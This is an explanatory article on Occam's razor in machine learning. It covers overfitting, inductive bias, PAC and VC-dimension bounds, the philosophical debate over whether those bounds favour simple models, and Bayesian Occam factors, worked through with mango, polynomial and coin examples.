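# Occam's razor and generalisation in machine learning: when simpler and modular models predict better on new inputs

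## What do overfitting, generalisation and simplicity mean in machine learning?

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule, called a model, from examples instead of a person writing it by hand. The model is useful only if it works on cases outside those examples. Occam's razor is the claim that when two models fit the same data equally well, the simpler one will predict better on new data. A related idea is that a model built from separate modules, each with its own sub-problem, can learn from fewer examples.

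According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William of Ockham*, the fourteenth-century philosopher advised against positing any kind of thing unless reason, experience or Scripture gives grounds for it, and the slogan about not multiplying entities appears nowhere in his texts. His principle was about what exists, and it became a rule for choosing models in the twentieth century. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys (1921) proposed giving simpler equations a higher probability in advance, and the statistician Hirotugu Akaike (1973) combined a model's fit with its number of adjustable parameters to estimate how well it would predict. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos later named the machine-learning version the "second razor", to distinguish it from the more modest advice that simple models are worth having for their own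 sake.

### Learning from examples

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of a shopper who wants to predict whether a mango is good from its colour (0 for dark green, 1 for dark brown) and its softness (0 for rock hard, 1 for mushy). The shopper has a record of mangoes already tasted. Each mango is an input, a point in a square, and its label is whether it was good. A *model*, also called a hypothesis or classifier, is a rule that maps inputs to labels. In this example, a model marks out a region of the square and predicts that every mango inside it is good. The *model class* is the set of all models a learning method can return, for instance every region with a straight edge running across the square. The *learner* is the procedure that takes the examples and returns one model from the class, in the simplest case the one that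 makes the fewest mistakes on those examples.

A model's *training error* is the share of mistakes it makes on the examples it learned from. The shopper cares about the *true error*, the expected share of mistakes on new mangoes from the same source. Nobody can compute this directly, because that would require every mango from the source. The usual estimate is the *test error*, the share of mistakes on examples kept away from the learner. A model *generalises* well when its success carries over to new inputs, and the difference between its true error and its training error is the *generalisation gap*.

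A model can have a small gap between its training error and its error on new inputs and still predict badly. For example, a rule that calls every mango good may be wrong about 40% of the recorded mangoes and 40% of the new ones. Good prediction requires both a low training error and a small gap, and much of the difficulty of machine learning is that steps which improve one tend to worsen the other.

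### A line and a cubic

Four data points are enough to show the conflict. Suppose the true rule is y = x, but the measurements are noisy, so the learner receives (0,0), (1,2), (2,1) and (3,3). Because the outputs are now numbers, we measure error by squared distance instead of counting mistakes.

If the model class contains only straight lines, the best fit is y = 0.3 + 0.8x. It misses the four points by 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, so its squared errors add up to 1.8. If the class contains all cubic curves, the best fit is y = x³ − 4.5x² + 5.5x, which passes through every point and has a training error of 0. The table also includes the best constant and the true rule. Its true-error column gives the average squared error on new noisy observations, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 3 and noise of the same average squared size (0.5) as in the four points.

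| Model | Training error, summed | Training error, per point | True error, per point | Prediction at x = 2.5 | Prediction at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, y = 1.5 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Line, y = 0.3 + 0.8x | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Cubic, y = x³ − 4.5x² + 5.5x | 0 | 0 | 1.37 | 1.25 | 14 |
| Truth, y = x | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 4 |

The cubic fits the training data perfectly but is the worst of the four on new data. At x = 2.5, between two of the training points, it predicts 1.25 when the true value is 2.5, and at x = 4 it predicts 14 when the true value is 4. This is *overfitting*, which means fitting the chance variation in these particular measurements along with the pattern. A cubic can pass through any four points with different x-values, even if the y-values are random, so its perfect fit is no evidence that it captures the underlying pattern.

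The constant has the opposite problem, *underfitting*. Its generalisation gap is zero, but it misses the upward trend because the model class is too restricted to contain a good rule, and more data would not help. The line comes close to the best possible true error of 0.50. Even the line overfits a little, since its training error of 1.8 is lower than the true rule's 2.0. Any learner that minimises training error will tend to overfit in this way, so what matters is how much.

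In the table, the training error falls at each step from constant to line to cubic. It cannot rise, because each larger class contains the smaller ones and so still includes their best models. The true error falls from 1.25 to 0.53 and then rises to 1.37. Plotting the true error against the complexity of the class gives a *U-shaped curve*, with underfitting on the left, overfitting on the right and the best model near the bottom.

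The best-fitting parabola for these four points happens to coincide exactly with the best-fitting line, so allowing a squared term adds no error here, though it usually adds some. If the noise in each observation is independent, with an average squared size of 0.5, then a fitted polynomial's squared distance from the truth, summed over the four inputs, averages 0.5 for every coefficient the learner can adjust. The total is 1.0 for lines, 1.5 for parabolas and 2.0 for cubics. A constant has one coefficient, which adds only 0.5, but its total is 5 higher because no constant follows y = x. Statisticians call the error from a class that cannot express the pattern *bias* and the error from reacting to random fluctuations *variance*. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) starts from this trade-off and asks why neural networks predict well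 in practice when in theory they have enormous variance. In some systems the test error even falls a second time once the class grows far beyond the size needed for a perfect fit, which is called double descent.

### When the cubic is right

So far we have assumed that the true rule is y = x. If the true rule is instead the cubic, and the measurements are exact, the four points and the two candidate models stay the same, but the line is now the worse choice. Its error is 1.05 at x = 2.5 and 10.5 at x = 4. Averaged over inputs between 0 and 3, its squared error is 0.63, while the cubic's is zero. Because the four points are identical in both situations, they can't be used to determine which rule is true.

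*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example using the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round after 18 as a clock wraps round after 12. An unknown function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and the task is to predict its value at 0. The line f(x) = x fits these points and predicts 0. A cubic beginning x³ − 4x² fits them equally well and predicts 9. The line can't be preferred just because it comes from a small class, since this arithmetic has 361 straight lines and 130,321 cubics, but also exactly 361 cubics that begin with x³ − 4x². A learner limited to lines predicts better than one limited to those cubics if the true function is the line, and worse if it is the cubic.

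Most people feel that the special class of cubics is a cheat because it was tailored to the data after the fact. Ebtekar and colleagues grant that they tailored it, and ask why the lines do not look tailored too. They say that preferring a low degree is a sensible habit, but that it fails on other functions people find simple, such as rounding down to the nearest ten. Counting all possible functions does not help, because the 19¹⁶ that agree with the three observations split evenly over the nineteen possible values at 0.

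The data alone never determine the next prediction, so the learner has to supply the rest. Whatever makes a learner favour some models over others that fit the data equally well is called its *inductive bias*. The term does not imply unfairness, and a learner without an inductive bias could only guess. Occam's razor is one proposal for what the inductive bias should be.

### Ruling models out and ranking them

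An inductive bias can take two forms. A *restriction bias* rules out some models. For example, a learner that can return only straight lines will never return a curve, no matter how many data points lie on one. A *preference bias* ranks the models but keeps them all available. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a soft inductive bias and argues that it is nearly always the better choice, because a designer seldom knows enough to rule out models without risking ruling out the true one.

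His running example is a polynomial of high degree with a penalty on its coefficients. The learner minimises

misfit + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ²

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is a number greater than 1, so that a coefficient costs more the higher its power. Take γ = 2 and the summed squared error as the misfit, and apply the formula to the four points. The cubic has no misfit, but its coefficients 5.5, −4.5 and 1 cost 60.5 + 81 + 8 = 149.5. The line has a misfit of 1.8 and a penalty of 1.37, or 3.17 in total, and wins easily. (The best score belongs to some other polynomial, slightly below the line's.) Giving up some fit to the training data in exchange for lower complexity, as here, is *regularisation*.

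The cubic loses on the current data, but it could still win with more. If the truth were the cubic and new data points kept falling exactly on it, the misfit of every straight line would grow with each point, while the cubic's score would stay at 149.5. Once there were around 600 data points, evenly spread between 0 and 3, the cubic would beat every line. A learner restricted to straight lines would still return a line after a million points.

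Wilson compared second-degree polynomials, fifteenth-degree polynomials, and fifteenth-degree polynomials with a penalty of this kind on three one-dimensional problems of differing complexity. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalised version did as well as or better than the others at every training set size. These are small artificial problems chosen to illustrate a principle, and the penalty suits them because low powers of x account for most of the shape of the curves he used. On a problem where higher powers matter more, the same penalty would slow learning.

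The same penalty can also be used to choose among models that fit the data equally well. Infinitely many fifteenth-degree polynomials pass through the four points. A learner that *interpolates*, or fits the training data perfectly, noise included, must still return one of them, and its inductive bias determines which. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this tie-breaking should be kept separate from regularisation, because the theory that justifies trading fit for simplicity does not automatically justify breaking ties by simplicity.

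### New inputs from the same source, and from a different one

True error is defined for new inputs that come from the same source as the training data. Classical learning theory relies on this assumption, known technically as "independent and identically distributed". For the shopper, it means that tomorrow's mangoes come from the same stall in the same way as yesterday's. If the stall changes supplier and the new variety is green when ripe, a model can have excellent test error on the old mangoes and fail on the new ones. A difference between the source of the training data and the source of the inputs the model receives in use is called a *distribution shift*.

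If the source in the example produces inputs between 0 and 3, then x = 2.5 is an ordinary new input and x = 4 is a shifted one. The cubic's error was 1.25 at x = 2.5 and 10 at x = 4, where the line's error was 0.5. The line's low error there depends on the true rule continuing as y = x beyond 3, which no amount of data from between 0 and 3 could have confirmed. A preference for simple rules may help or hurt under distribution shift, and we can't tell which from low test error on data from the old source.

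### Three things that can be simple

The line is simpler than the cubic in three separate ways. It has fewer coefficients, it bends less, and it comes from a smaller class of functions. The example therefore cannot show which of these properties helped the line predict better. Philosophers also recognise different kinds of simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes a theory that assumes few kinds of thing from one with few and concise principles. For example, astronomers who posited Neptune assumed an extra object, which let them keep the laws of planetary motion simple.

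In machine learning, simplicity can be a property of a model's *description*, such as its number of coefficients, its number of branches, or the number of bits needed to write it down. This kind of simplicity is the easiest to measure but the least stable, because it depends on the language used for the description. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of *Hamlet*, whose text takes many pages to write out, fewer if compressed, and only three words, "Text of Hamlet", for a reader who knows the play by heart. Similarly, a notation with a single symbol for the curve x³ − 4.5x² + 5.5x would make that cubic shorter to write than a straight line.

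Simplicity can also be a property of the *function* a model computes, meaning the pattern of its outputs, regardless of how the function is written. The polynomial 0x³ + 0x² + 1x + 0 has four coefficients but computes the simplest function in the example. This distinction matters for neural networks because a network with millions of adjustable weights may still compute a very regular function. Mingard and colleagues measure the simplicity of functions in small networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs. Such a network has 128 possible inputs, so its function is a string of 128 zeros and ones, and they call the function simple if that string compresses well. This measure does not use the weights, but it depends on the compression method and the order in which the inputs are listed.

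Finally, simplicity can belong to the *model class*. A simple class in this sense has low *capacity*, meaning little flexibility to fit arbitrary labels. For yes-or-no classification, the standard measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A class with few parameters can still have high capacity. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) gives the standard example, the curves y = sin(αx). Their only parameter is α, yet a suitably large α can match any labelling of arbitrarily large sets of suitably placed points, so the class has infinite VC dimension.

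A small class can also consist entirely of models more complex than lines. The 361 cubics beginning x³ − 4x² form a class as small as the class of lines, so a guarantee that depends only on the number of models in the class applies equally to both. The computer scientist Judea Pearl noticed in 1978, as Sterkenburg reports, that the simplicity of the individual models was "only incidental" in arguments of this type, and that an arbitrary collection of the same size would have given identical results. Sterkenburg takes this as a reason to apply the word "simple" to classes, whose capacity stays the same however the models are written down. The everyday version of the razor, which tells a person to keep the simpler of two particular models, is about individual models and needs some further argument.

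## What does learning theory prove about simple models?

Learning theorists have proved that choosing from a small class of models limits the risk of picking one that fits the training data only by luck. The simplest proof covers a finite list of models and takes a few lines. It depends on the number of models but not on their form, so people have argued since 1978 about whether it supports Occam's razor at all.

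### Ruling out luck

Suppose the mango shopper writes down a list of rules, tastes m mangoes, and picks a rule that got every one of them right. The rule may be a bad one that was lucky. Call a rule bad if its true error is above some tolerance ε, such as 5%. A bad rule classifies a randomly drawn mango correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. If the draws are independent, it classifies all m correctly with probability at most

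(1 − ε)ᵐ

For ε = 0.05 and 100 mangoes this is about 0.6%, so a single bad rule will rarely get them all right. But if the list holds 2²⁰ rules, roughly a million, each with a true error of just over 5%, then about 6,200 of them will get all 100 mangoes right by luck.

The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. For a class H containing |H| rules, the chance that any bad rule fits all the examples is therefore at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most |H|e^(−εm). The shopper wants this to be no more than δ, the risk of an unlucky sample that she is willing to run. Solving for m gives

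m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With ε and δ both set to 0.05, the formula gives these numbers:

| Rules in the class | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 338 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) | 1,447 |

Doubling the list costs only about 14 more examples, because the size of the class enters through its logarithm.

The bound holds however the mangoes' colours and textures are distributed. It requires that the examples come independently from the same source as the future mangoes, that the shopper fixes the list before tasting, and that some rule on the list fits perfectly. The 5% risk means that, over repeated samples, the procedure will let a bad rule through at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the particular rule the shopper chose has a 95% probability of being good.

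If no rule fits perfectly, the shopper needs the training error of every rule to be close to its true error. The same summing argument, combined with a standard limit on how far an average differs from its expected value, gives m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ)/(2ε²). For about a million rules and a gap of at most 0.05, this requires 3,511 examples instead of 338.

### From small classes to short descriptions

So far, simplicity has meant only that the class contains few models. *Occam's razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987) connected the size of the class to the length of a model's description. If a learner writes each model as a string of at most L bits, the class contains fewer than 2^(L+1) models, so the bound above applies.

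Suppose the shopper records 1,000 yes-or-no features of each mango and considers rules such as "soft, brown and not bruised". A rule can require a feature, forbid it or leave it out, so there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ rules and the bound is 22,033 examples. About 1.3 billion of those rules use three or fewer features, and if the shopper considers only those, 481 examples are enough.

The shopper seldom knows in advance how long the right rule is. Blumer and colleagues showed that a fast method that always finds a rule close to the shortest one that fits is enough for learning from a reasonable number of examples in a reasonable time. This helps because finding the very shortest rule is NP-hard for many kinds of rule, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case.

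Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, give the exact condition. Let n be the length of an input and s the length of the shortest description of the true rule. An *Occam algorithm* is a learner that always returns a model which fits all m examples and whose length is at most

(n·s)ᵃ · mᵇ, with b less than 1

The requirement on b makes the definition useful. A learner can always fit the data by storing every example in a table, but the table grows in proportion to m, and the number of possible tables then grows too fast for the bound ever to take effect. If the description grows more slowly than the data, the bound takes effect once there are enough examples. For a learner whose models never exceed 10√m bits, with ε = δ = 0.05, this happens at about 19,400 examples, whose labels the learner has compressed into fewer than 1,400 bits. Kearns and Vazirani accordingly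 describe learning as a form of data compression.

### Classes with infinitely many models

Counting the rules in a class doesn't work for most classes that people use, because they contain infinitely many rules, as the class of straight lines does. An infinite class can still be easy to learn. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives the example of learning which men have a "medium build", where the true rule is a range of weights combined with a range of heights. This rule is a rectangle on a chart of weight against height, and the learner draws the tightest rectangle around the men it has seen labelled "medium build".

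The learner's mistakes all lie in the border between its rectangle and the true one. Along the inside of each side of the true rectangle, consider a strip just wide enough to contain a new man with probability ε/4. If the sample includes a man in every strip, the border lies within the strips and has a total probability of at most ε. A given strip contains none of the m men in the sample with probability at most (1 − ε/4)ᵐ. Since there are four strips, (4/ε)ln(4/δ) examples are enough to keep the error at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. When ε and δ are both set to the usual 5%, this is 351 examples, about as many as a list of a million rules requires, even though there are infinitely many rectangles.

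To handle infinite classes in general, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis counted the ways a class can label a set of points instead of counting its models. A class *shatters* a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters.

Some rules draw a straight line across the mango square and predict "good" on one side. Three points that do not lie on a line have eight possible labellings, and some line produces each of them. Lines cannot produce every labelling of any four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from all three. If the four points form a quadrilateral, no line puts one pair of opposite corners on one side and the other pair on the other. The VC dimension of these rules is therefore 3. The rectangles have VC dimension 4, and a finite class H has VC dimension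 at most log₂|H|, since shattering d points takes at least 2ᵈ different models.

The central theorem of the field is that a class has a uniform guarantee exactly when its VC dimension is finite. "Uniform" means that for any ε and δ, one sample size works for every source of data and every model in the class at once. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved the core of this in 1971, and Blumer and colleagues connected it to the notion of learnability that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.

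Finite capacity is necessary because, for any number of examples m, a class with infinite capacity can label some set of 2m points in every possible way. After the learner has seen m of those points, the class still contains models that fit them perfectly and give any labels to the rest. Finite capacity is sufficient because a class with finite VC dimension can produce only a small fraction of the possible labellings of a large sample. For example, 100 points have about 10³⁰ possible labellings, but a class of VC dimension 3 can produce at most 166,751 of them. The proof can then sum over labellings, much as the earlier proof summed over rules.

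The general theorem can require many more examples than a particular problem needs. For a learner that fits its data perfectly, the 1989 paper sets the number of examples at the larger of (4/ε)log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε)log₂(13/ε). This gives 5,135 for rectangles, where the argument about strips gave 351. The formula has to hold even for the worst source and the worst learner of this kind. Sterkenburg cites experiments from 1992 in which much smaller samples were enough.

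### One parameter, unlimited capacity

Capacity grows with the number of parameters for polynomials, but the sine curves, with their single parameter α, break the pattern. A small case shows how one number can match any labels. Let the model predict "yes" whenever sin(αx) is positive. Take the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and suppose the labels are yes, no, yes. Setting α = 101π gives

- sin(10.1π) ≈ 0.31, so yes
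- sin(1.01π) ≈ −0.03, so no
- sin(0.101π) ≈ 0.31, so yes

The recipe for any set of labels is to start with 1, add 10 if the first point is a "no", 100 if the second is, 1,000 if the third is, and so on, then multiply the total by π. Each added term shifts its own point by half a wave, which flips that point's sign. It shifts points to the left by at most a twentieth of a wave, too little to flip them, and points to the right by whole waves, which leaves their signs unchanged. The digits of one number can therefore encode any list of labels, so a perfect fit by this kind of sine curve is no stronger evidence than a perfect fit by a lookup table.

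### Two ways of using the guarantee

*Empirical risk minimisation* means choosing the model with the lowest training error ("risk" is another word for error). Suppose the class is small enough, and the sample large enough, that training error and true error differ by at most 0.05 for every model in the class. The chosen model's true error is then at most 0.05 above its training error, which is no higher than the training error of the best model, the one with the lowest true error. The best model's training error is at most 0.05 above its true error. The chosen model's true error is therefore at most 0.10 above the best model's.

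This guarantee does not show how good the best model in the class is. A richer class may contain a better model, but its guarantee is weaker, and a class with infinite VC dimension has no uniform guarantee.

*Structural risk minimisation*, also due to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, lets the data help with this choice. The learner arranges classes in a sequence H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, for example polynomial boundaries of degree one, two and three. Each class in the sequence has a finite VC dimension, even though all of them together may not. The learner also gives each class a weight w(n), with weights adding up to no more than 1, which divides the accepted risk δ among the classes. It then returns the model that minimises

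training error + C·√((VCdim(Hₙ) + ln(1/w(n)) + ln(1/δ)) / m)

where C is a constant and Hₙ is the class in the sequence that gives the model the smallest penalty. This is a form of regularisation.

The preference for simple classes weakens as the number of examples grows. Suppose C is 1, δ is 0.05, and 100 classes have equal weight. With 1,000 examples, a model from a class of VC dimension 25 is preferred to one from a class of VC dimension 3 only if its training error is at least about 8 percentage points lower. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 2.5 points is enough.

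### Is it simplicity or scarcity?

The proof of the bound for short descriptions uses only the number of short strings, although the bound looks like a proof of Occam's razor and Blumer and colleagues presented it under that name. Pearl's 1978 remark about arbitrary collections of the same size therefore applies here too. He concluded that "[n]o logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility".

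In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, Shalizi (2010) numbers all possible classification rules and, given n data points, considers only those whose number has the form p^(p^p), where p is a prime no greater than n. With 200 data points there are 46 such primes. The chance that any of these rules with a true error of 5% or more fits all 200 points is at most 46 × 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.16%. Yet almost all of the rules are extremely complicated. The third one, for p = 5, already has a number with 2,185 digits and would take more than 7,000 bits to write out. Shalizi concludes that the guarantee for simple rules comes from there being few of them, and that any equally small set of complicated rules would have the same guarantee.

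*PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, by the philosopher Daniel Herrmann (2020), defines an "Anti-Occam" algorithm. ("PAC", for "probably approximately correct", is the usual name for Valiant's framework.) An Occam algorithm keeps only the simplest models in each class, and the Anti-Occam algorithm keeps the same number of the most complex ones. The proof that an Occam algorithm can learn from a given number of examples also works for the Anti-Occam algorithm, with the same number of examples. If the first result justified a preference for simple models, the second would justify a preference for complex ones, so Herrmann concludes that neither does. He adds that a restricted class is useless unless it contains a model close to the truth, and that the argument for simple models depends mostly on this unstated assumption.

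In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) defend the algorithms against part of this criticism. An Occam algorithm needs no extra assumption that its restricted class contains a good model, because its length limit is always at least the length of the true rule. Herrmann's mirror image has no such guarantee. If a language has infinitely many descriptions, there is no most complex one to start from. Even if the learner gives each function a single description, the class of functions with descriptions above a certain length is enormous. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible inputs and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions, and removing the functions with descriptions of 20 bits or fewer hardly changes that total. For a class of that size, the bound requires 14,256 examples, far more than the number of possible inputs.

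Herrmann had objected that it would be more interesting to prove the converse, that learnability implies the existence of an Occam algorithm. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt did so in 1990 for many classes, namely those in which a model with a finite list of exceptions added is still in the class. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) removed a technical limitation of their proof, that the permitted length of the model depended on δ.

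Keinath-Esmail and Louis nonetheless agree with Herrmann's conclusion. They regard the 1987 paper's references to Occam's razor as "decorative prose", and they think the converse theorem establishes only that an Occam algorithm exists for these classes, not that it is better than other learners. They see a practical advantage in description length. Because it starts at zero, a learner who knows nothing about the target can raise the limit on description length step by step until the class includes the target. They concede that any other discrete measure with a minimum value could play the same role.

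That concession seems to me to settle most of the dispute. A learner could try Shalizi's prime-numbered rules before all others, and the guarantee would have the same form, with rules earlier in the order needing fewer examples. Ordering rules by description length is convenient, but which rules are short depends on the language. Shalizi notes in his comment on the exchange that this applies equally to Occam algorithms and Herrmann's.

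### Sterkenburg's case for simple classes

If the theorems do not favour simple models, they may still favour simple classes. Sterkenburg defends this position in the published version of his paper, from 2025, and a follow-up from 2026 lays the argument out in two premises:

1. To have the guarantees for empirical risk minimisation, a learner must keep the model class simple, in the sense of a low VC dimension.
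2. A learner should aim to have those guarantees.

The central theorem states that a model class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Its quantitative form gives a stronger guarantee for classes with a lower dimension. A learner should therefore aim to keep the class simple.

This result does not assume that the truth is simple. For a simple class, the gap between training error and true error is small whatever the source of the data. If the truth is complicated and the class contains nothing close to it, a high training error will probably show that the class was a poor choice. With an unlimited class, training error gives no such warning, because the learner can always reduce it to zero.

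The argument's weak point is the claim that a learner should aim for the guarantees. Taken without limit, this claim would have the learner choose the simplest class, which has a VC dimension of 0 and contains a single model. That class has an excellent guarantee but leaves nothing to learn. Sterkenburg therefore says that a learner should make the class as simple as its knowledge of the problem allows. Someone who knows little can't justify a small class, so the argument offers them little. The argument also no longer fits much current practice, since designers of large neural networks usually choose very rich classes.

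The 2026 paper extends the argument to such cases. Sterkenburg considers classes that are too rich for empirical risk minimisation but that a learner can divide into a sequence of simple ones. The premises are now these:

1. To have the guarantees of structural risk minimisation for a rich class, a learner must trade fit for simplicity.
2. A learner should aim to have those guarantees.

Learning theory does not quite prove that a learner must trade fit for simplicity to have guarantees for a class of infinite VC dimension. Sterkenburg proves that empirical risk minimisation, which picks the model with the lowest training error, fails for every such class. For any large sample size m, a source can draw evenly from 2m points and give a third of its examples the wrong label. The class is flexible enough to match every label, so the learner memorises the wrong ones too. With probability greater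 than 1/45, its true error is at least 1/48 above that of a good model in the class. These numbers are small, but they do not shrink as m grows, because each m has its own source that causes this failure. The proof does not rule out another method that has the guarantees without trading fit for simplicity. Sterkenburg mentions cross-validation, which repeatedly tests models on held-out parts of the data, as a candidate.

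These guarantees are stronger or weaker depending on where the best model lies, which raises the question of why a learner should want them. Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco (2022), in *Simple Models in Complex Worlds*, compared the two methods on a simple class and a complex one. By Sterkenburg's account, the bound for structural risk minimisation was better when the true rule lay in the simple class and worse when it lay in the complex one. That makes preferring simplicity look like assuming that the world is simple.

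Sterkenburg answers that the bet is very lopsided. His example uses 100 equally weighted nested classes, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. The table uses his formula with δ = 0.05 to compare the guarantees for structural risk minimisation and for empirical risk minimisation on the largest class. A value below 1 means that structural risk minimisation has the tighter guarantee.

| VC dimension of the smallest class containing the best model | Size of the error term, relative to empirical risk minimisation |
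|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 |
| 25 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.75 |
| 75 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.02 |

The learner's error term is smaller in 95 of the 100 cases and about 2% larger in the worst case. The reduction comes from putting the classes in some order, and the increase comes from the extra ln 100 in the formula.

A small loss does not help much if the guarantee for the largest class was already useless. Sterkenburg replies that the learner still finds out something useful from the result, without assuming that an early class contains the truth. If the method returns a model with low training error from an early class, the guarantee is tight and the learner can use the model. If the training error is high, the tight guarantee means that the true error is probably high too, and the learner should rethink the classes. If the model comes from far along the sequence, its fit to the data must have outweighed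 a large penalty, which is a sign that the ordering suited the problem badly.

I find this a convincing defence of trading fit for simplicity when the learner has a reasonable sequence of classes, but it is a much weaker claim than the everyday razor. Sterkenburg cites the statistician Peter Grünwald's remark that a strategy "cannot be true or false", only clever or stupid. Starting with simple classes can be clever in a complicated world, because a small sample would not let the learner identify a complicated rule.

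### What the learner must already know

The learner must choose the sequence of classes, and the theory does not determine that choice. A learner could sort polynomials by degree, which seems natural, or put the cubics beginning x³ − 4x² before the straight lines, and the guarantee would have the same form either way. No sequence works for every problem, as the no-free-lunch theorems make precise. If inputs can take infinitely many values, no sequence of finite-capacity classes can cover all possible rules.

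The guarantee also requires the learner to choose the classes before drawing the sample. Without this restriction, someone in the four-point example could find the cubic that passes through the points and declare a class containing only that cubic. The class would have VC dimension 0 and training error 0, so structural risk minimisation would select it. A single cubic chosen before the sample was drawn would almost certainly have missed the points. The same restriction rules out inventing a language after seeing the data to make a favoured model short.

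Finally, the learner needs reason to think that future inputs will come from the same source as past ones and that the recorded features are relevant to the answer. A shopper who records only the price of each mango and considers a small class of rules will quickly find that none of them work. Neither a larger class nor a better penalty will help.

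## Why do Bayesian and compression methods favour simpler models?

Bayesian and compression methods favour simpler models because a flexible model class has to divide its probability among many possible data sets, which leaves less for each. This penalty follows from the rules of probability, but its size depends on choices that those rules don't determine. The guarantees of learning theory instead come from having few models to choose from, and they hold just as well if those models are complicated.

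### A coin that may be bent

Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and records a particular sequence with six heads. One model class contains only the fair coin, and a more flexible class contains a coin for every possible chance of heads. The flexible class fits better because its best member, a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, gives the sequence a probability of 1/837, while the fair coin gives it 1/1,024.

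A Bayesian does not compare best fits. Before seeing the data, the Bayesian spreads probability over the models in each class, in a distribution called a *prior*, and then averages the probability of the data over that prior. The average is the *marginal likelihood*, also called the *evidence*:

P(data | class) = ∫ P(data | θ) p(θ) dθ

where θ is the chance of heads and p(θ) is the prior. For the fair coin it is just 1/1,024. With a uniform prior on θ, every number of heads from 0 to 10 is equally likely in advance, with a probability of 1/11. The 210 sequences with six heads share that 1/11, so each gets 1/2,310.

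Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods. If the prior odds are equal, the posterior odds are about 2.3 to 1 for the fair coin. If the sequence has nine heads, the flexible class divides its 1/11 probability of nine heads among only ten sequences, and the posterior odds are about 9.3 to 1 for the flexible class.

| Heads in 10 | Sequences with that many heads | Flexible class, per sequence | Fair coin, per sequence | Odds |
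|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 252 | 1/2,772 | 1/1,024 | 2.7 to 1 for fair |
| 6 | 210 | 1/2,310 | 1/1,024 | 2.3 to 1 for fair |
| 7 | 120 | 1/1,320 | 1/1,024 | 1.3 to 1 for fair |
| 8 | 45 | 1/495 | 1/1,024 | 2.1 to 1 for flexible |
| 9 | 10 | 1/110 | 1/1,024 | 9.3 to 1 for flexible |

The fair coin assigns 66% of its probability to results of four, five or six heads, while the flexible class assigns only 27%. A balanced result therefore favours the fair coin, but an unbalanced one strongly favours the flexible class. Lancaster University's course notes *Bayesian statistics 331-Week 2* calculate a 90% probability that the coin is biased when the result is nine heads.

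A Bayesian who wants to predict the next toss can average the predictions of both classes, weighted by their probabilities, instead of picking one. After six heads in ten tosses, the fair coin has a probability of 69%, and the averaged chance of another head is about 53%. After nine heads in ten, that chance is about 80%.

### The Occam factor

The physicist David MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), split the marginal likelihood into two parts:

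evidence ≈ best-fit likelihood × Occam factor

With one parameter and a prior spread evenly over a range, the *Occam factor* is the width of the range that remains plausible after seeing the data, divided by the width of the original range. For six heads, the factor is about 0.36, and the best-fitting bent coin makes the data only 1.2 times as probable as the fair coin does, which is too small a gain to offset the factor. For nine heads, the factor is 0.23, but the best-fitting bent coin makes the data about 40 times as probable as the fair coin does, which more than offsets it.

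Each additional parameter usually brings another such factor. MacKay's (2003) textbook chapter *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* gives the example of the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. Most people continue it with 15 and 19, by adding 4 each time. A cubic rule that replaces each number x with −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11 also fits perfectly, but continues with −19.9 and 1,043.8. MacKay lets the starting number and the added number be any integers from −50 to 50, and the cubic's three coefficients be fractions with numerators in the same range and denominators up to 50. The evidence is then about 1 in 10,000 for the class of "add n" rules and 2.5 in a trillion for the class of cubics. If the two classes are equally probable beforehand, the simpler one is about forty million times as probable once the sequence is known.

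These figures depend on the ranges MacKay chose, as he acknowledges. *Bayesian model selection for linear regression* (2015) sets up the same coin problem with a uniform prior, calls that prior debatable, and suggests that one with peaks at 0.47 and 0.53 might be more realistic for a tampered coin. If the bent coin must have exactly one of those two values, the lead after nine heads in ten shrinks from 9.3 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1. An example from Green Tea Press, which follows a discussion by MacKay, uses a euro coin that landed heads 140 times in 250 spins:

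| Prior for the biased coin | Evidence relative to the fair coin |
|---|---|
| Exactly 56% heads, chosen after seeing the data | 6.1 |
| 40% or 60% heads, equally likely | 1.3 |
| Peaked at 50%, falling steadily to zero at 0% and 100% | 0.84 |
| Uniform from 0% to 100% | 0.47 |

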